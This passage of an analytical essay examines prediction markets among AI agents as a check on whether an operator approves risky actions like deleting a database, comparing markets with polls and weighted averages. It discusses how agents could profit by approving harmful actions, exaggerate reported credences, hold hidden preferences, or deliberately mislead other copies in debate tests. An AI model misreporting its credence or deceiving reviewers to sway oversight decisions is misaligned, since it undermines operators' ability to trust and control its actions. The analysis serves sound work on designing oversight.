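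Returning the money after a rejection creates a more serious problem. Suppose the LMSR price is 95 cents, and the last trader thinks the chance of safety is only 50%. If the trader moves the price to 50 cents, the operator rejects the deletion and the trader earns nothing. If it stops at 90 cents, the operator approves the deletion and the trader earns about $32 on average. The trader makes money only by letting through a deletion that it thinks has a 50% chance of causing serious harm.

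Refunds also change what the price means. Suppose the operator separately checks each action, and the check passes every safe action and catches 80% of unsafe ones. Traders get their money back on actions that fail the check, so they care only about those that pass. A trader with a credence of 0.7 that an action is safe should value the contract at 0.7/(0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2), or 92 cents, which is the right probability of safety for an action that passes the check. But if the operator drops the check because of prices like this, only 70% of the actions it approves will be safe.

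Giving every option some chance of being chosen would restore the traders' incentives, but the operator would sometimes have to carry out actions that traders consider dangerous. The operator might be able to try those actions in an isolated copy of the system instead. It could also have trusted experts review a random tenth of the rejected actions, settle those contracts at the probability the experts assign, and multiply the payments by ten. A risk-neutral trader would then gain as much on average from correctly opposing an action as from correctly supporting one. But traders would be betting on what the experts will think, so they would profit by predicting the experts' mistakes.

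### What positions reveal

An operator can see which contracts each agent holds as well as the price π. If the agents have log utility and no outside stake, the operator can calculate each agent's credence c from its position x and bankroll w, using the formula c = π + xπ(1 − π)/w.

A price of 70 cents could come from five reviewers who all have a credence of 0.7, or from four with a credence of 0.85 and one with a credence of 0.1. In the first case nobody trades. In the second, if each starts with $100, the four hold about 71 "yes" contracts each and the fifth has sold 286. An operator deciding whether to delete a database would want to know what the fifth reviewer had noticed, but can't tell from the price alone that it disagrees.

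The formula is reliable only if the agents have log utility. At a price of 70 cents, an agent with a credence of 0.9 and γ = 2 buys about 58 contracts per $100, from which the formula would infer a credence of 0.82. With γ = 0.5, the same agent would buy 130 contracts and the formula would give 0.97, so an operator could mistake the agent's willingness to take risks for near certainty.

Trading records can be useful even when they don't reveal exact credences. Rothschild and Sethi (2015), in *Wishful Thinking, Manipulation, and the Wisdom of Crowds*, used individual transactions from Intrade's market on the 2012 US presidential election to identify a range of trading strategies that the price alone would not have shown. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* describes a study in which Bossaerts and colleagues identified informed traders in LMSR markets from their trades alone. These traders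 were a small minority, and markets that included them produced better forecasts.

Prices and positions don't show why an agent believes what it does. *Evidence Markets* (2026) proposes paying traders to disclose their evidence so that later traders can learn from it. In the database example, if a reviewer found that the payroll system still uses the database, that fact would help the operator more than the reviewer's exact credence would.

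### When agents report their credences

The operator can remove some of the distortions. Giving every agent the same bankroll stops richer agents' opinions from counting more, though the bankrolls will diverge as bets settle. Resetting them after each question keeps the weights equal, but the bankrolls then no longer reflect the agents' past results.

An operator can remove differences in attitudes to risk by having each agent report its credence and using fixed code to calculate a Kelly bet from it. If the agents have equal bankrolls, the market price is then the mean of the reported credences, which the operator could calculate without running a market.

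Letting agents keep the winnings from such bets could make their reports less honest. Suppose the price is 70 cents and a risk-neutral agent has $100 and a credence of 0.8. If it reports 0.8, the code buys 48 contracts and the agent's expected profit is $4.76. If it claims to be certain, the code spends the whole $100 on 143 contracts and the expected profit rises to $14.29. Many of the strongest models are close to risk-neutral in tests, so they could plausibly have this incentive. A proper scoring rule would remove the incentive to exaggerate.

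Interests in the outcome are harder to remove. The operator can give reviewers the same reward whether or not it approves the action, and can avoid using the model that proposed it. But it can't be sure that training hasn't given the reviewers a preference of their own. To check, the operator can describe the same action to a reviewer twice, once with a reward for approval and once without, and see whether its credence changes. This would show how the reviewer responds to a known reward, but it could miss a preference that is present both times.

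Using different models reduces shared mistakes, though only modestly in Begin and colleagues' tests. This diversity would help an average of reports for the same reason it helps a market.

### Markets compared with asking and averaging

Most of the direct evidence on whether to run a market or just ask for probabilities comes from studies of people. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov et al., 2017) randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to forecast geopolitical events either by trading in a market or by stating probabilities in a poll. The study covered 261 events over two seasons, and market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of the poll in both seasons.

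The polls did better once Atanasov and colleagues put forecasters in teams, gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and corrected the average for systematic over- or underconfidence. These polls beat the market, with the biggest advantage early in long-running questions. A market therefore combines opinions better than a plain average does, but not necessarily better than a carefully weighted one.

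Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, studied a prediction market whose traders also stated their own probabilities. Combining those probabilities with the market prices gave significantly more accurate forecasts than the prices alone. The prices did not fully reflect what the traders knew, even though the traders could have profited by trading on it.

*AIA Forecaster* (2025) combined AI forecasts with prices from human markets. On heavily traded questions, the prices were more accurate than the AI, but a combination that gave the AI about a third of the weight was more accurate than either. On another set of questions, where the AI was more accurate, adding the price didn't improve the forecasts. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) reports that the average of several models' forecasts had about twice the Brier score of a human prediction market, which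 means much larger errors. These results compare AI forecasts with human markets, so they can't show whether AI agents would forecast better by trading with one another.

Luo and colleagues come closer to that question with a wagering scheme in which each model states a probability and a wager that sets its weight. In one test, eight copies of a model answered medical questions, but only one copy, chosen at random each time, saw a relevant research abstract.

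| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One copy without the abstract | 63.1% |
| Plain average of eight copies | 67.2% |
| Average weighted by wagers | 87.1% |
| One copy with the abstract | 87.6% |

The plain average lost most of the informed copy's information. Each copy had learned from past payments to wager more when it had an advantage, so the weighted average was nearly as good as the informed copy alone. The gain was smaller with four different models that had no private information. Their accuracy on a broad knowledge test rose from 85.2% with plain averaging to about 87% with weighting, about the same as the best single model.

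Weighting agents by their stated confidence doesn't always give the informed agent the most weight. Luo and colleagues also built forecasting questions in which the evidence often made the right answer less certain. The informed copy became less confident than the others, so weighting by confidence gave worse forecasts than a plain average. The learned wagers still gave the informed copy the most weight.

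This scheme keeps some of a market's incentives but has no market price. It needs past questions with known answers so the models can learn when to wager.

### Where a market has an advantage

The strongest reason to run a market is that it can reward people or agents for finding information the operator doesn't know exists. An average of forecasts can include only the agents the operator thought to ask. In an open market, an engineer who knows that the payroll system depends on the database can sell contracts without being invited. This advantage mostly disappears if the operator chooses all the traders and gives them the same documents.

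Markets can also combine facts in ways that averaging the agents' credences can't. In Galanis's Hard puzzle, the median price ended far above every agent's starting credence. But if the agents all work for one operator, it can ask each of them for its fact and give all the facts to a single model, without giving the agents an incentive to keep secrets. Markets among people also miss some information. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* cites Page and Siemroth's analysis of 664 experimental markets, in which prices reflected almost all public information but less than half of the traders' private information.

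Markets also automatically give more weight to agents with good records. How much this helps depends on how much the agents differ in accuracy. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found that the single best model in a tournament on the prospects of new ventures was more accurate than simple averages or votes. But the researchers identified that model only after seeing the results, and an operator would need a long enough record to identify it in advance.

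Losing money may also limit the influence of agents that lie. Begin and colleagues compared their LMSR market with a debate among ten copies of the same model. When one copy was instructed to mislead the others, the debate was right 74.0% of the time and the market 67.6%. When nine copies were misleading, the debate's accuracy fell to 44.0%, worse than guessing between the two answers, while the market's was 59.6%.

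The copies in the market kept their winnings from one question to the next, so the misleading ones may have lost money and influence as the test went on. Begin and colleagues did not test whether this explains the difference. Misleading copies could lose money between questions only because the researchers knew the right answers and could settle each bet before the next question. If a market refunds every bet on a rejected action, an agent that lied about that action would lose no money.
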